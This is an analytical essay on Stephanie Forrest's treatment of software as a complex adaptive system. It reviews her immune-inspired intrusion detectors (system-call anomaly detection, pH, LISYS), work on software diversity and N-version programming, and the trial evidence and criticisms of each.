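# Stephanie Forrest on computing and cybersecurity as complex adaptive systems

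## Forrest's argument that software behaves like an ecosystem

Stephanie Forrest is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who applies ideas from biology to computer security and software engineering. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1985 (curriculum vitae, Forrest 2022). Her adviser was John Holland, whose general theories of adaptation she and Melanie Mitchell later surveyed in *Adaptive Computation* (2016). Holland later helped found the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. Forrest's profile on the institute's website, *Stephanie Forrest*, lists her involvement there as starting in 1989 and says she advised the US State Department on cyber policy for a year in 2013–2014. Her security research borrows from the immune system, and her later work with software engineers applies mutation and selection to programs.

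Forrest's central idea is that networked software is a complex adaptive system, in which many diverse agents interact locally, selection favours some over others, and the resulting large-scale patterns feed back on the agents. This definition follows *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023), a comparison of computer security with biological defence whose 22 authors include Forrest. The paper gives financial systems as another example. In software, the agents are programs, machines and the people who write and use them. For example, once enough people install one web browser, site builders write for it, which gives the next user a further reason to install it.

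### The argument of "Computation in the Wild"

*Computation in the Wild* (Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues, 2002), which Oxford University Press published as a book chapter in 2004, gives the fullest statement of the idea. It starts from the fact that programs now arrive over networks from strangers, run beside other programs they were never tested with, and break when somebody upgrades the operating system. It calls these surroundings a software ecosystem, meaning the programs, machines and people among which software spreads, runs and changes.

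Engineers usually manage complexity through modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that interact as little as possible. If the parts were independent, the system would be "linear" in the physics sense. The behaviour of the whole would be the sum of the behaviours of the parts, f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and an engineer could check each part alone. Interactions between parts break this linearity. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, relies on its table of names being correct. A process that needs a reply from another process will wait indefinitely if none comes. Even in a modular design, one wrong or missing answer at run time can stall everything that depends on it. The problem gets worse as the system grows, because ten components make 45 possible pairs and a thousand make 499,500.

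Nobody designs or directs the whole of such a network. Where a system is so large and distributed that it has no effective single point of control, Forrest and colleagues expect evolutionary forces, which they also call market forces, to shape it. Software that people copy has reproductive success, and a component that they replace is an evolutionary dead end. *The Case for Software Evolution* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) later described how this happens. Programmers copy code from one program to another (inheritance), make small changes to it (mutation), and join modules from different programs (recombination). On this argument, computing systems resemble naturally evolved systems much more closely than they resemble bridges or buildings, and anyone who hopes to influence them should plan accordingly.

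### How well the steps hold

Schrom and colleagues word the premise about control as a matter of degree, which it is. They observe that a few operating systems and chip designs now account for almost all the computers in the world, and that businesses have standardised on a few platforms. A company that can change the software on all its customers' machines in one night has control that no species in a forest has. Still, it controls only its own product, not the other programs on those machines or the attackers who study them. The premise is therefore strong for the network as a whole but much weaker for one vendor's platform.

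The account of copying needs more revision. In *Biologically-Inspired Design*, the IBM researcher Steve White pointed out that almost nothing useful on a computer copies itself, and he treated self-replication as a near-certain sign of a virus. People do the copying, so selection depends on buyers, programmers and administrators, who favor what they can see, such as price and features. They copy hidden security flaws along with the rest. The evolutionary view is useful here because it explains why bad code can prosper. The treatment of death is less convincing. Forrest and colleagues count a patched component as an evolutionary dead end, but the patched version usually keeps most of the old code and looks more like offspring. Which description fits depends on whether the unit that reproduces is the line of code, the module or the product, and anyone who wants to measure fitness in software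 has to choose one.

Programmers plan and natural selection does not, but Forrest and colleagues argue that human intelligence in the loop "does not necessarily change the nature of the evolutionary process". Valverde (2025), at the Institute of Evolutionary Biology in Spain, similarly thinks it superficial to separate technology from living systems mainly because humans build it, and he cites the climate crisis as evidence of how poorly people plan technology. Schrom and colleagues, including Forrest, treat foresight as more important. They note that genetic change proceeds in small steps, while an engineer can in principle replace a whole design at once and prepare for an attack that has not yet happened. But they add that history constrains engineers too, and that many security measures carry the same burdens as evolved ones.

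A programmer's edit is an informed guess about what will work, unlike a random mutation. After release, though, the edit's survival depends on users, rival programs and attackers whom the programmer cannot survey. So the claim seems right about what happens to software in the network but overstated as a description of how people write it. Le Goues and colleagues offer some quantitative support, citing research that attributes regularities such as Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to evolutionary processes. I would call this evidence weak, because ordinary learning from experience could also produce smooth curves.

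Bridge builders also copy, vary and combine older designs, so descent with modification does not by itself distinguish software from bridges. The difference is how much can change after construction. A bridge usually has one owner, a known load and a fixed site, whereas a program's users, purpose, supporting libraries and hardware can all change during its life, often without its author's knowledge. Forrest's argument depends mostly on these changes and the lack of central control.

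In 2013 Forrest told newspaper readers that computers and networks have reached a level of complexity, and face challenges, that have much in common with those of organisms and ecosystems, though she said directly that computers are not alive. In February 2026 she said in ASU News' *From wannabe high school math teacher to Regents Professor* that software and computing are "becoming more like biology over time". Part of her evidence was that many random changes to a program have no observable effect, just as many genetic mutations have none. This finding shows that software resembles biology, but someone would have to make the same measurement on older and newer software to show that the resemblance is growing.

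### The principles and what they ask of a computer

If networked software resembles an evolved system, designers might borrow the features that keep evolved systems going. Forrest and colleagues list seven: modularity, autonomy, redundancy, adaptability, distribution, diversity and disposable components. They also discuss homeostasis. They chose features that had proved useful in their own research and do not claim that the list is complete. An earlier version, in *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997), drew only on the immune system and included "imperfect detection", the idea that a defence can miss some attacks and still be worth having.

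Modularity in a body means cells and organs with boundaries, which help to contain damage. Programmers already divide software into modules, but in biology each part is much more responsible for its own dealings with the others. A software module built on this model would check where a message came from before acting on it. Cells are also autonomous, in that they maintain themselves, and divide or die, without waiting for central orders. The equivalent software component would have several goals at once, so it could clear out unused memory while waiting for numbers to add together. Forrest and colleagues would have it stop after an error only as a last resort, whereas the traditional view is that a program should stop because its output is no longer reliable.

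The immune system is also distributed. Its cells detect and respond to infection throughout the body, with no central control for a pathogen to destroy. A distributed computer system likewise spreads a task over many machines, so that losing one does not stop the task. LISYS, the network intrusion detector used to illustrate these principles, works in a similar way.

Bodies can survive losing cells because they constantly replace them, and some cells die on schedule. Forrest and her coauthors find the same strategy in Apache, a widely used web server. One long-lived process only creates and manages worker processes, each of which answers a set number of page requests and then dies. A fatal error kills one worker and leaves the server running. Scheduled death also limits gradual problems such as memory leaks, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it.

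Mazurczyk, Drobniak and Moore (2015), in *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology*, see a limit to disposability, because an ecosystem can lose individual organisms, while the operators of a power grid or a military network cannot accept any loss or corruption. Forrest and colleagues have a partial answer: make the disposable unit small. Nobody wants to lose a computer, but few people notice the loss of one process among hundreds. This deals well with crashes but does much less about theft, since a process may send out a customer's records before it dies.

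Redundancy gives organisms more than one way to do the same job. If one molecular pathway fails, another can often take over. Engineers tend to keep identical spares, which protect against a broken part but not against a design flaw they all share. Diversity protects against shared flaws. Immune systems vary across a population, so a disease that defeats one individual may fail against the next, and computers that differed in the right ways would not all fall to one attack. Forrest and her coauthors acknowledge that uniformity also has advantages, since identical copies cost less to distribute and programmers can debug them more easily.

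Adaptability and homeostasis are opposite ways of responding to change. An adaptable component changes its internal rules to suit its surroundings, as an animal does when it learns, while a homeostatic one changes how it interacts with its surroundings to keep its internal state steady, as a body does with its temperature. Forrest and colleagues think software currently adapts badly, since a small change in a program's context often forces a person to correct file locations or install new libraries. Linux packaging tools handle some of this at installation, and the researchers want programs to keep making such adjustments themselves for as long as they are in use.

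Computers already have some homeostasis, including temperature control and the scheduling of processes, but it fails under real stress. An operating system that treats every process fairly slows them all to a crawl when demand becomes extreme. IBM's AIX system responded by killing processes at random, which could include the most essential ones. Forrest and her coauthors prefer a graded response, such as that of pH, Anil Somayaji's extension to Linux, which delays a program in proportion to how abnormally it has recently behaved.

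### What "The Case for Software Evolution" asks engineers to give up

Several of these principles reflect a general preference for survival over strict correctness. That preference is easy to accept for a web server that drops one request in a million, but not for a bank's ledger. Le Goues and colleagues applied this preference to software engineering and asked which of the field's working assumptions it would overturn. Their motive was partly economic. They cite estimates that maintenance can account for up to 90% of the cost of a typical software project, and a Mozilla developer's complaint in 2005 that almost 300 bugs appeared every day, far too many for Mozilla's programmers to handle.

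Le Goues and colleagues mainly criticize the goal of provable correctness. Researchers who build program analysis tools prize soundness, which means that when a tool declares a program free of some kind of error, it really is. Le Goues and colleagues consider advance proof problematic for software that interacts with a changing environment, and observe that organisms succeed without it. They would rely more on test suites, which are sets of inputs with expected results, and let these evolve along with the program. Their criticism is partly fair, because a proof covers only the specification and assumptions that went into it, and both can go out of date. But proof can still be useful, most likely for a bounded component with a stable job, and Le Goues and colleagues themselves cite Xavier Leroy's formally certified compiler component.

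Giving up soundness also calls into question the usual standards for acceptable software. Forrest and her coauthors cite experiments by Martin Rinard and others in which a program keeps running through an error that would normally crash it, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They argue that continuing to run may often be better than failing completely. Engineers would then need new measures of quality, because "has no known errors" would no longer be the goal.

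Separation of concerns is the practice of giving each part of a system one job so that its designer can ignore the rest. The sharpest such division is between hardware and software, which lets a programmer write code with little thought for the circuits. Organisms also have boundaries, but theirs are richer and allow more interaction across them. Le Goues and colleagues suspect that the strict division between hardware and software is poorly suited to changing, energy-limited environments. They give less support for this than for their other points, and it conflicts with engineers' reason for the division, which was to make systems simple enough to understand.

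Finally, engineers expect every copy of a program to be the same. The automated repair method developed by Forrest and her co-authors, which mutates a faulty program until it passes its tests, could fix the same program differently on different machines. They accept that the copies would diverge, and welcome this because diversity offers protection.

They therefore propose that it is time to "get the human out of the loop". They argue that modern software has outgrown human comprehension, so machines should take over more of its development and maintenance. The proposal is in some tension with the earlier claim that human involvement need not change the evolutionary character of software. If that claim is right, automation makes the process faster and cheaper but doesn't change its nature. But besides supplying variation, the people it removes notice when a program does something that nobody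 asked for.

Evolving software would be harder to oversee, for reasons that follow from details Forrest and her colleagues give. They concede that tools for generating tests at scale produce inputs but not the correct outputs, so unless a program crashes, a machine often cannot tell whether it has passed. A person still has to say what the right answer is, and any behaviour the tests leave out goes unexamined. When copies of a program diverge, inspecting one also reveals less about the others. If the test suite evolves too, someone has to check that its standards don't drift. Human work would move from writing code to deciding what counts as acceptable, which is hard to do for a system that, by the group's own premise, nobody fully understands.

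### Objections to reasoning from biology

The National Research Council's *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005) contains the best-known general objection. The committee behind it wrote that biology can serve as an existence proof, since an organism that repairs itself shows that self-repair is possible. This gives engineers a reason to try but doesn't show them how. Knowing that diversity helps species survive, for example, does not tell anyone how much or what kind of diversity a computer network needs. The committee added that organisms do many things at once and so do none of them optimally, and that traits left over from their ancestors can hide the principle an engineer is looking for. With few successful cases to go on, it judged that the question was still open.

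The same committee supplied much of the reply, arguing that an engineer can take a principle or mechanism from biology without taking its weaknesses, and that even mistaken biology can lead to a good design. Its example of this was computer security based on immunology. On this view, a design should be judged by how well the finished system performs. Forrest's programme then remains useful as a source of ideas, but the resemblance to living things does not support any particular design.

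White gave an example of how a resemblance can mislead. In 1991 a forecaster named Tippett reasoned that computer viruses would multiply like bacteria in a dish, and he and others feared a worldwide pandemic within months. Viruses instead spread slowly and, at their peak, infected at most a few percent of computers. White's colleague Jeffrey Kephart and others then explained the data with models that allowed for cures and for people exchanging diskettes mostly within small groups. These models also came from biology, specifically the mathematics of epidemics, but their assumptions were explicit and the modellers could check them against real machines. White made a similar complaint about an early virus detector of Forrest's. He estimated that a version that followed biology strictly would need nearly 400 gigabytes of storage to do what ordinary checksums could do in under four megabytes,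 though he acknowledged that Forrest might not advocate following biology so strictly.

In a passage that White quotes, Somayaji and colleagues in Forrest's group had already warned that imitating biology might bring in assumptions that suit an immune system but not a computer. They said they had no interest in imitating biology for its own sake.

Schrom and colleagues identify perhaps the most important of those assumptions. Natural selection favours immune systems that help their owners leave more offspring. It does not select for comfort, or for survival after reproduction ends, which helps to explain why immune systems decline in old age and why bodies tolerate some parasites. People who defend computers have to repel attacks, protect data, keep the machine pleasant to use and hold down costs. A defence copied faithfully from biology could therefore allow losses that its users would not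 accept.

Engineers who use artificial selection can reply that they choose the criterion, so they can reward a design for protecting data as well as for staying up. This reply holds to the extent that they can state the criterion in a form a machine can check. Checking whether a server is running is easy for a machine, but detecting a leak that leaves every program working normally is much harder.

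## Trials of security systems modelled on immunity

An immune system has to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders. To build a computer defence on the same plan, Forrest's group needed a definition of "self" that a machine could check. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined it by the order in which a running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. The group chose system calls because a program does its damage through them.

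Their method, a form of anomaly detection, learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can in principle catch new attacks, which a list of known attacks cannot. The researchers monitored only programs that run with an administrator's privileges. Intruders gain most by subverting these programs. The programs also do narrow, repetitive jobs, so their normal behaviour is easier to learn than a person's.

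### Learning a program's normal behaviour

The detector slides a short window along a record of a program's calls and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. Forrest and her coauthors illustrate this with a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) Looking three places ahead gives this table:

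| Call | Next call | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

If a later run has open instead of mmap as its fourth call, four of its pairs are missing from the table: open with another open three places later, read with open two places later, open with open immediately after it, and open with getrlimit two places later. A run of L calls with a lookahead of k allows k(L − (k + 1)/2) comparisons, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The new run therefore scores 4/18, or 22% abnormal. One changed call changes several pairs, so even a brief departure shows up. But the table doesn't record what the calls refer to, so opening a password file looks the same as opening a letter.

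The main test used sendmail, a complicated program that delivers email. The group sent 112 test messages designed to cover its normal range of behaviour, which produced over 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 table entries. The small table matters because if sendmail normally produced nearly every possible sequence, nothing it did could look abnormal. Other common programs scored roughly 5–32% abnormal against sendmail's table.

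Forrest and colleagues then ran three successful attacks on sendmail and one on lpr, a printing program. In these four attacks, between 0.3% and 5.3% of sequences were abnormal at the longest window. Two failed attacks also produced abnormal sequences, as did a harmless fault in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other endlessly. The fault scored 2.3%, slightly above the printing attack's 2.2%, so the score alone could not show whether unusual behaviour was malicious. The experiment also did not measure the rate of false positives, which are alarms raised by harmless behaviour, because the group had built the table to cover all its normal test messages and had set no threshold for an alarm.

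In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) measured the false-alarm rate on data from real use. They switched to whole sequences of ten calls and scored each new sequence by the number of positions in which it differed from the nearest normal one. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. After training on 700 jobs, with the threshold set just low enough to catch the printing attack, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data halved the false-alarm rate.

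Some of these alarms were useful. When the researchers trained on the first 700 jobs in order, only six false positives remained. Three of those came from a machine without the file that connects lpr to the printing service, so the job probably never printed. The researchers found that MIT and the University of New Mexico had quite different normal tables for the same program, yet the attack could be detected with either table. This supports the idea that each site can have its own "self". The evidence on error rates is thin because it comes from one program and one attack. The method would also miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, or any attack that leaves the calls in their usual order.

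### Slowing a program instead of stopping it

A detector that errs twice a day can still be worth having if its errors do little harm. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) thought it infeasible to eliminate false positives, because new legitimate activity keeps occurring on computers, so they changed the response instead. Their Linux extension, pH (process homeostasis), tests this idea by watching every program on a machine and delaying the system calls of any that behave oddly.

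pH delays each call a program makes by a constant times 2ⁿ, where n is the number of anomalous calls among the program's last 128. At the setting used in the tests, one anomaly meant a delay of 0.08 seconds per call, four meant 0.64 seconds, and twelve would mean 164 seconds. "Computation in the Wild", by Forrest and colleagues, describes the delay as proportional to the number of recent anomalies, which understates how steeply it rises.

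This rule suits an unreliable detector because it doesn't require deciding whether an anomaly is an attack. A single false anomaly delays the program by about ten seconds in total, spread over the next 128 calls, whereas killing the program would make the user lose whatever it was doing. A real attack tends to produce several anomalies close together, and the doubling soon makes the program too slow to be useful to the intruder.

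Somayaji and Forrest tested pH on three attacks that gave an intruder full control of the machine. Delays alone stopped one, which exploited a Linux kernel flaw through sendmail, by holding it up for at least two hours. The other two, which used a hidden password and a memory overflow in a remote login program, still succeeded, but slowly. To stop them, pH also had to refuse an anomalous program's requests to launch another program, which is closer to the all-or-nothing response it was designed to avoid. Refusing these requests did not stop the sendmail attack, so pH needed both methods to stop all three.

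The monitoring had little effect on speed in ordinary use. It slowed a long compilation by about 4% and a search through the file system by almost 10%, and left the frame rate of a video game unchanged. False alarms caused more trouble. Small programs such as desktop clocks repeat themselves so often that pH soon treated their behaviour as settled, then slowed them when the user moved a window. A graded response limits the harm of such an error only if other programs can manage while the delayed one waits. When pH made the same mistake with the program that controls the display, the delay could freeze the user's whole session.

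### How LISYS detects strange connections

LISYS applies anomaly detection to a network, where "self" is the set of connections that computers normally make. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000) describes how LISYS monitors the packet that opens each connection and encodes the connection's details as a string of 49 bits. Eight bits identify the local computer, 32 the remote one, one the direction of the connection and eight the type of service.

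Each detector is also a string of 49 bits. It matches a connection if the two strings agree in at least r consecutive positions. With r = 4, for example, 10010001 matches 10110000, because the fourth to seventh bits agree, but it doesn't match 10110010, because at most three consecutive bits agree. LISYS used r = 12. The chance that a random string matches a given detector is then about 2⁻¹² × (37/2 + 1), or one in 210. A hundred independent detectors, which take up only about 600 bytes, would together match more than a third of all random strings. Real attacks are harder to cover, because many resemble normal traffic.

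LISYS produces its detectors by negative selection, generating them at random and discarding those that match normal behaviour. The body screens some immune cells the same way before releasing them. LISYS tests each new detector on network traffic for four days and replaces it if it matches anything in that time. A detector that passes stays in use for two weeks on average before LISYS replaces it too.

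A detector in service must collect ten matches before it raises an alarm, and its count falls by about one a day. This activation threshold makes detectors more likely to respond to bursts of matches, on the assumption that attacks, unlike harmless oddities, come in bursts. When several detectors on one computer start to find matches, the threshold on that computer drops for a while. This helps detect an attack spread over many sources, none of which would set off an alarm alone.

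When a detector raises an alarm, a human operator has a day to confirm it. This confirmation is called the "second signal", after a signal that certain immune cells need before they attack, usually from damaged tissue. If the operator doesn't reply, LISYS deletes the detector. A confirmed detector can become a memory detector, which lasts indefinitely and raises an alarm at its first match.

Each computer scrambles the bits in its own way before comparing them. Some hostile strings are so similar to normal ones that any detector matching them would also match normal traffic and fail its training. Scrambling changes which strings have this problem, so one computer may detect a hostile string that another cannot.

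### The trials of LISYS

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 50 days of traffic among 50 computers in the University of New Mexico's computer science department. They had logs of seven real incidents on that network. Most were probes for weak services, and at least one ended with a compromised computer. They ran LISYS off-line on simulated traffic with the same frequencies as the recorded traffic. Each of the 30 runs simulated 30 days of normal activity, at 25,000 connections a day, before the incidents began.

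LISYS detected all seven incidents and averaged 1.76 false alarms a day. The researchers also varied or removed individual mechanisms, which gives some evidence about the biological principles behind them:

| Mechanism | Principle | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | Adaptability | False alarms fell from 15 a day with half a day's training to 1.7 with four days |
| Activation threshold | Imperfect detection | Raising it from one match to ten cut false alarms nearly tenfold |
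| Second signal | Autonomy, in part | Cut false alarms to a third |
| Limited lifetimes | Disposable components | Without them, memory detectors brought no improvement on repeated attacks |
| Memory detectors | Adaptability | Detection of a set of strange connections rose from 25% to 75% on a second exposure |
| Different scrambling on each computer | Diversity | Up to three times better detection of hostile strings that resemble normal ones |

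They gave no figure for distribution but inferred from the design that losing a few computers would weaken LISYS only gradually. This is plausible because the computers don't depend on one another for detection. The second signal counts only partly towards autonomy because a person supplies it.

The rate of false alarms was low partly because Hofmeyr and Forrest excluded traffic to web and file-transfer servers, about a third of all connections. They did so because these servers constantly communicate with unfamiliar computers and so have no stable set of normal partners. The system would have missed an attack on those services.

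Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman, in *Revisiting LISYS* (2002), repeated the trial with a simplified version on six computers behind a firewall. Training periods and thresholds again reduced false alarms, but detection was less consistent than before. LISYS detected two of the five attacks in a first group, a flood of connections and an attack on a file server. It detected nothing in the first half of a second group, but easily recognised a full scan of the network's services. Much of this inconsistency may be because LISYS monitored only the packets that open connections. The researchers cite an informal survey suggesting that a perfect detector limited to those packets would find at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack.

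Other researchers doubted negative selection itself. With one setting, Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley failed to produce a single valid detector in a day, and with another they could not produce enough to cover the possible attacks. Balthrop and colleagues replied that Kim and Bentley had used an alphabet of ten symbols and tried only r = 4 and r = 9. With ten symbols, each step in r changes a detector's coverage about tenfold, so coverage at the two settings differs by a factor of about 100,000, and the values in between were not tested. This is a fair answer to the claim that the method cannot work, but it also shows how much the method depends on finding a good representation. *Foundations of r-contiguous Matching in Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2009) still listed poor scaling and high false positive rates among the problems that experiments had revealed.

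### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who read the alarms. In a hypothetical network with a million events a day, 20 of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since there are only 20 malicious events to find. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall fiftyfold, to about 0.002%.

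LISYS raised 1.76 false alarms per 25,000 daily connections, or 0.007%. That is a good rate, but it would still mean about 70 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily connections. Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), citing Axelsson (2000), write in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System* that intrusion detectors have historically had unacceptably high false positive rates.

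In the invented case, LISYS's mechanisms can raise the share of alarms that are true, but they can also miss attacks. Suppose that an activation threshold cuts the 1,000 false alarms to 100, as the tenfold effect in the trial would suggest, but that five of the 20 malicious events go undetected because they are isolated and never reach the threshold. The operator now sees 15 true alarms among 115, or 13%. If second signals then reduce the false alarms to 33, the share rises to 31%, and the daily total has fallen from about 1,020 alarms to 48. This calculation assumes that the two effects multiply, which the trials did not establish.

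Second signals have another drawback. LISYS treats an alarm as false if the operator does not respond, so operators need not answer mistaken alarms. But if an operator is too busy to answer a correct alarm, LISYS deletes the detector that raised it. The mechanism therefore works worst when there are the most alarms.

Hofmeyr and colleagues give a reason to accept some missed attacks. If an intruder has to pass three independent defences and each misses 30% of attacks, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three. False alarms add up, so three defences that each raise two a day produce six a day in total. The argument is sound if the defences fail independently, but defences trained on the same traffic may well miss the same attacks.

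### Learning while normal behaviour changes

Glickman and colleagues place LISYS within machine learning and point out two difficulties. It trains only on examples assumed to be normal, which can't rule out that all behaviour is normal, so the designers have to set the boundary between normal and abnormal themselves, through choices such as the value of r. Normal behaviour also changes as people install programs and machines join the network, so a detector trained once will raise more and more false alarms.

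LISYS deals with drift by continually replacing its detectors. Shorter detector lifetimes let it adapt faster but leave more detectors in training. With four days of training and fourteen of service, a detector spends 4 of its 18 days, or 22%, unable to raise an alarm, which is close to the 23% that Hofmeyr and Forrest measured. Halving the service period would raise this share to 36%.

Retraining also makes the system vulnerable, because a system that learns from current behaviour can learn to treat an attack as normal. If hostile traffic is common enough during training, LISYS discards the detectors that would have matched it. Balthrop and colleagues saw a mild case in their second group of attacks. LISYS lost some detectors this way during the first half, but it didn't need them to detect the second half.

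pH has the same weakness. It keeps one table in use and another in training, and if a program's anomalies pass a set limit, it adopts the training table and treats similar behaviour as normal from then on. Somayaji and Forrest recommend a limit below ten on a new system, to quiet the false alarms, and at least 20 later, so that pH doesn't automatically learn the behaviour of attacks. It also clears the training table after a dense cluster of anomalies. They still considered it an ongoing risk that pH would come to accept intrusions.

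Attackers also adapt, and one who knows what a detector treats as normal can try to stay within it. Replacing detectors and varying them between computers makes gaps in detection harder to predict. Neither measure shows whether a gradual change is an attack or a new habit, because LISYS classifies activity mainly by how often it occurs. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the operator's confirmation. Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped eventually to replace that confirmation with signs of actual damage, reported by a separate detector on each computer, but they were then still investigating the idea.

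## Evidence on diversity from deployed software

LISYS varied its detectors from one computer to the next. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, had already proposed varying the software itself, so that an attack written for one machine would fail on most others. They were concerned about software monoculture, in which many machines run the same software and so share its flaws. Song, in *Automated and Adaptive Diversity for Improving Computer System Security*, illustrates the danger with the Code Red worm, which infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours through a single flaw.

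### Varying what users do not notice

A programming language defines what a program must compute but leaves many details open, such as where in memory each item goes. Compilers usually settle these details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues wanted each machine to settle them at random. Many attacks depend on these details, but correctly written programs do not, so users should notice no change. They preferred to make the changes late, ideally when a program loads, because compiling a separate copy for each machine costs more, and paying people to write several versions costs even more.

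To test whether diversity could protect software, Forrest and her colleagues changed a compiler so that it added a random amount of unused space, between 8 and 64 bytes in steps of 8, to the larger blocks of memory that a program sets aside for its functions. This stopped a known attack on lpr, the printing program. The two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed as before, and they estimated that the method needs 10–15% more of this memory. Stopping one attack on one program shows only that the method can work. The padding also has only eight possible sizes, so if only one padded block mattered, an attack tuned to one copy would still work on about one copy in eight, or 125,000 machines in a million.

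Security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Forrest and her coauthors replied that passwords and keys are secrets too, and that a random layout gives each machine another secret, which legitimate programs never need. They conceded that randomization would not fix flaws in what a program is written to do, and that it could break harmless programs that accidentally depended on the usual layout.

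### Randomised memory and randomised instructions

Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS now apply the idea of software diversity to memory by default, through address space layout randomisation. The system puts a program's code, libraries and data at different addresses each time the program starts. An attacker who needs to know an address has to guess it, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Randomisation adds little overhead, because the system has to choose addresses anyway.

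Randomizing memory addresses mainly protects against attacks that corrupt memory. If a second flaw reveals one address, an attacker can often work out others from it. Repeated guessing can also succeed if there are few possible positions. Every copy still follows the same logic, so an attacker can exploit a mistake in that logic on all of them.

Instruction-set randomisation scrambles a program's instructions with a random key as the program loads and unscrambles each one just before it runs. Code that an intruder injects was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense. Forrest's list of security papers, *CyberBio*, includes two on this method, from 2003 and 2005. The method stops only injected code, so an intruder can still misuse instructions already in the program or change its data. Unscrambling also takes time, particularly in software, and the method has not come into general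 use.

Neither method changes what a program computes. *The Complex Science of Cyberdefense* (Forrest, 2015) proposed populations of programs that do differ in what they compute, to avoid single points of vulnerability.

### Running several versions side by side

An older technique, N-version programming, runs several versions of a program on the same input and compares their outputs. *Back to the future* (Espinoza, Wood and colleagues, 2022), which Forrest co-wrote, applies it to microservices, the small single-purpose programs from which companies such as Netflix build their websites. The paper's system, RDDR, sends each request to every version of a microservice and compares the replies. It passes the reply on if all the versions agree and closes the connection if they don't. To steal data, an attacker therefore needs an input that makes every version leak the same thing.

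Healthy versions also disagree sometimes, for example when each generates a random session number. To account for this, RDDR includes two identical copies, called the filter pair, and ignores anything on which they differ. Developers have to list other harmless differences, such as version numbers, by hand.

RDDR blocked all ten attacks in the trial. Eight used published flaws in real software, and two used programs written to be vulnerable. Depending on the test, the versions were rival products, old and new releases, different libraries or differently configured copies. In one test they differed only in memory layout. The attacker tried to make the program reveal an address, but each copy gave a different one, so RDDR cut the connection. Comparing copies thus closes one of the gaps in layout randomisation. Cox, Evans and colleagues had used the same reasoning in *N-Variant Systems* to design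 a defence that needs no secrets, because an attacker would have to compromise all the variants at once with the same input.

These results provide less evidence about undiscovered flaws. Except in the memory-layout test, the researchers chose versions knowing that at least one lacked the flaw. The tests showed that RDDR detects a difference when there is one, but they did not measure how often rival versions would differ on a flaw that nobody has found. In one test, the second database blocked the attack because it did not support the feature that the attack used. A legitimate user of that feature would also have lost the connection.

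Three copies of a database used about three times the memory and processing power of one. With eight clients, throughput was 10% lower and delay 11% higher than for a single database behind an ordinary proxy. Espinoza and colleagues limit the running cost by protecting only the services most at risk. In GitLab, a platform for sharing source code, they replicated one service out of nine, which would add 33% to the running cost if all the services cost the same. RDDR cannot detect an intruder with a stolen password, since every version would accept it. An attacker who can make the versions' outputs differ at will can keep interrupting the service.

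### How often independent programs fail together

The value of software diversity depends on whether versions written by different people have different flaws. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But eight failed together on some inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

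If three programs each fail independently on a fraction p of inputs, a majority of them fails on a fraction 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004, or 40 per million inputs, for a majority of three. If failures were independent, the majority rate would be about 1.5 per million. Voting cut failures about 17-fold, rather than the nearly 500-fold expected under independence.

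A small overlap in failures is enough to produce the observed rate. If the programs failed independently, a given second program would fail 0.07% of the time when the first one fails. Raising that figure to an average of between about 2% and 6% would produce the observed rate, depending on how often all three programs fail together.

Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the technique, blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a process closely related to the one Avizienis favoured, had also found that failures were not independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the original experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The table applies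 the formula above to the average failure rate in each experiment, which somewhat overstates the figure expected under independence when programs differ in quality.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three, if independent | Majority of three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs | 700 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 20 programs, NASA-led study | 6,000 | 108 | 200 |
| 48 programs by AI coding agents | 387 | 0.45 | 131 |

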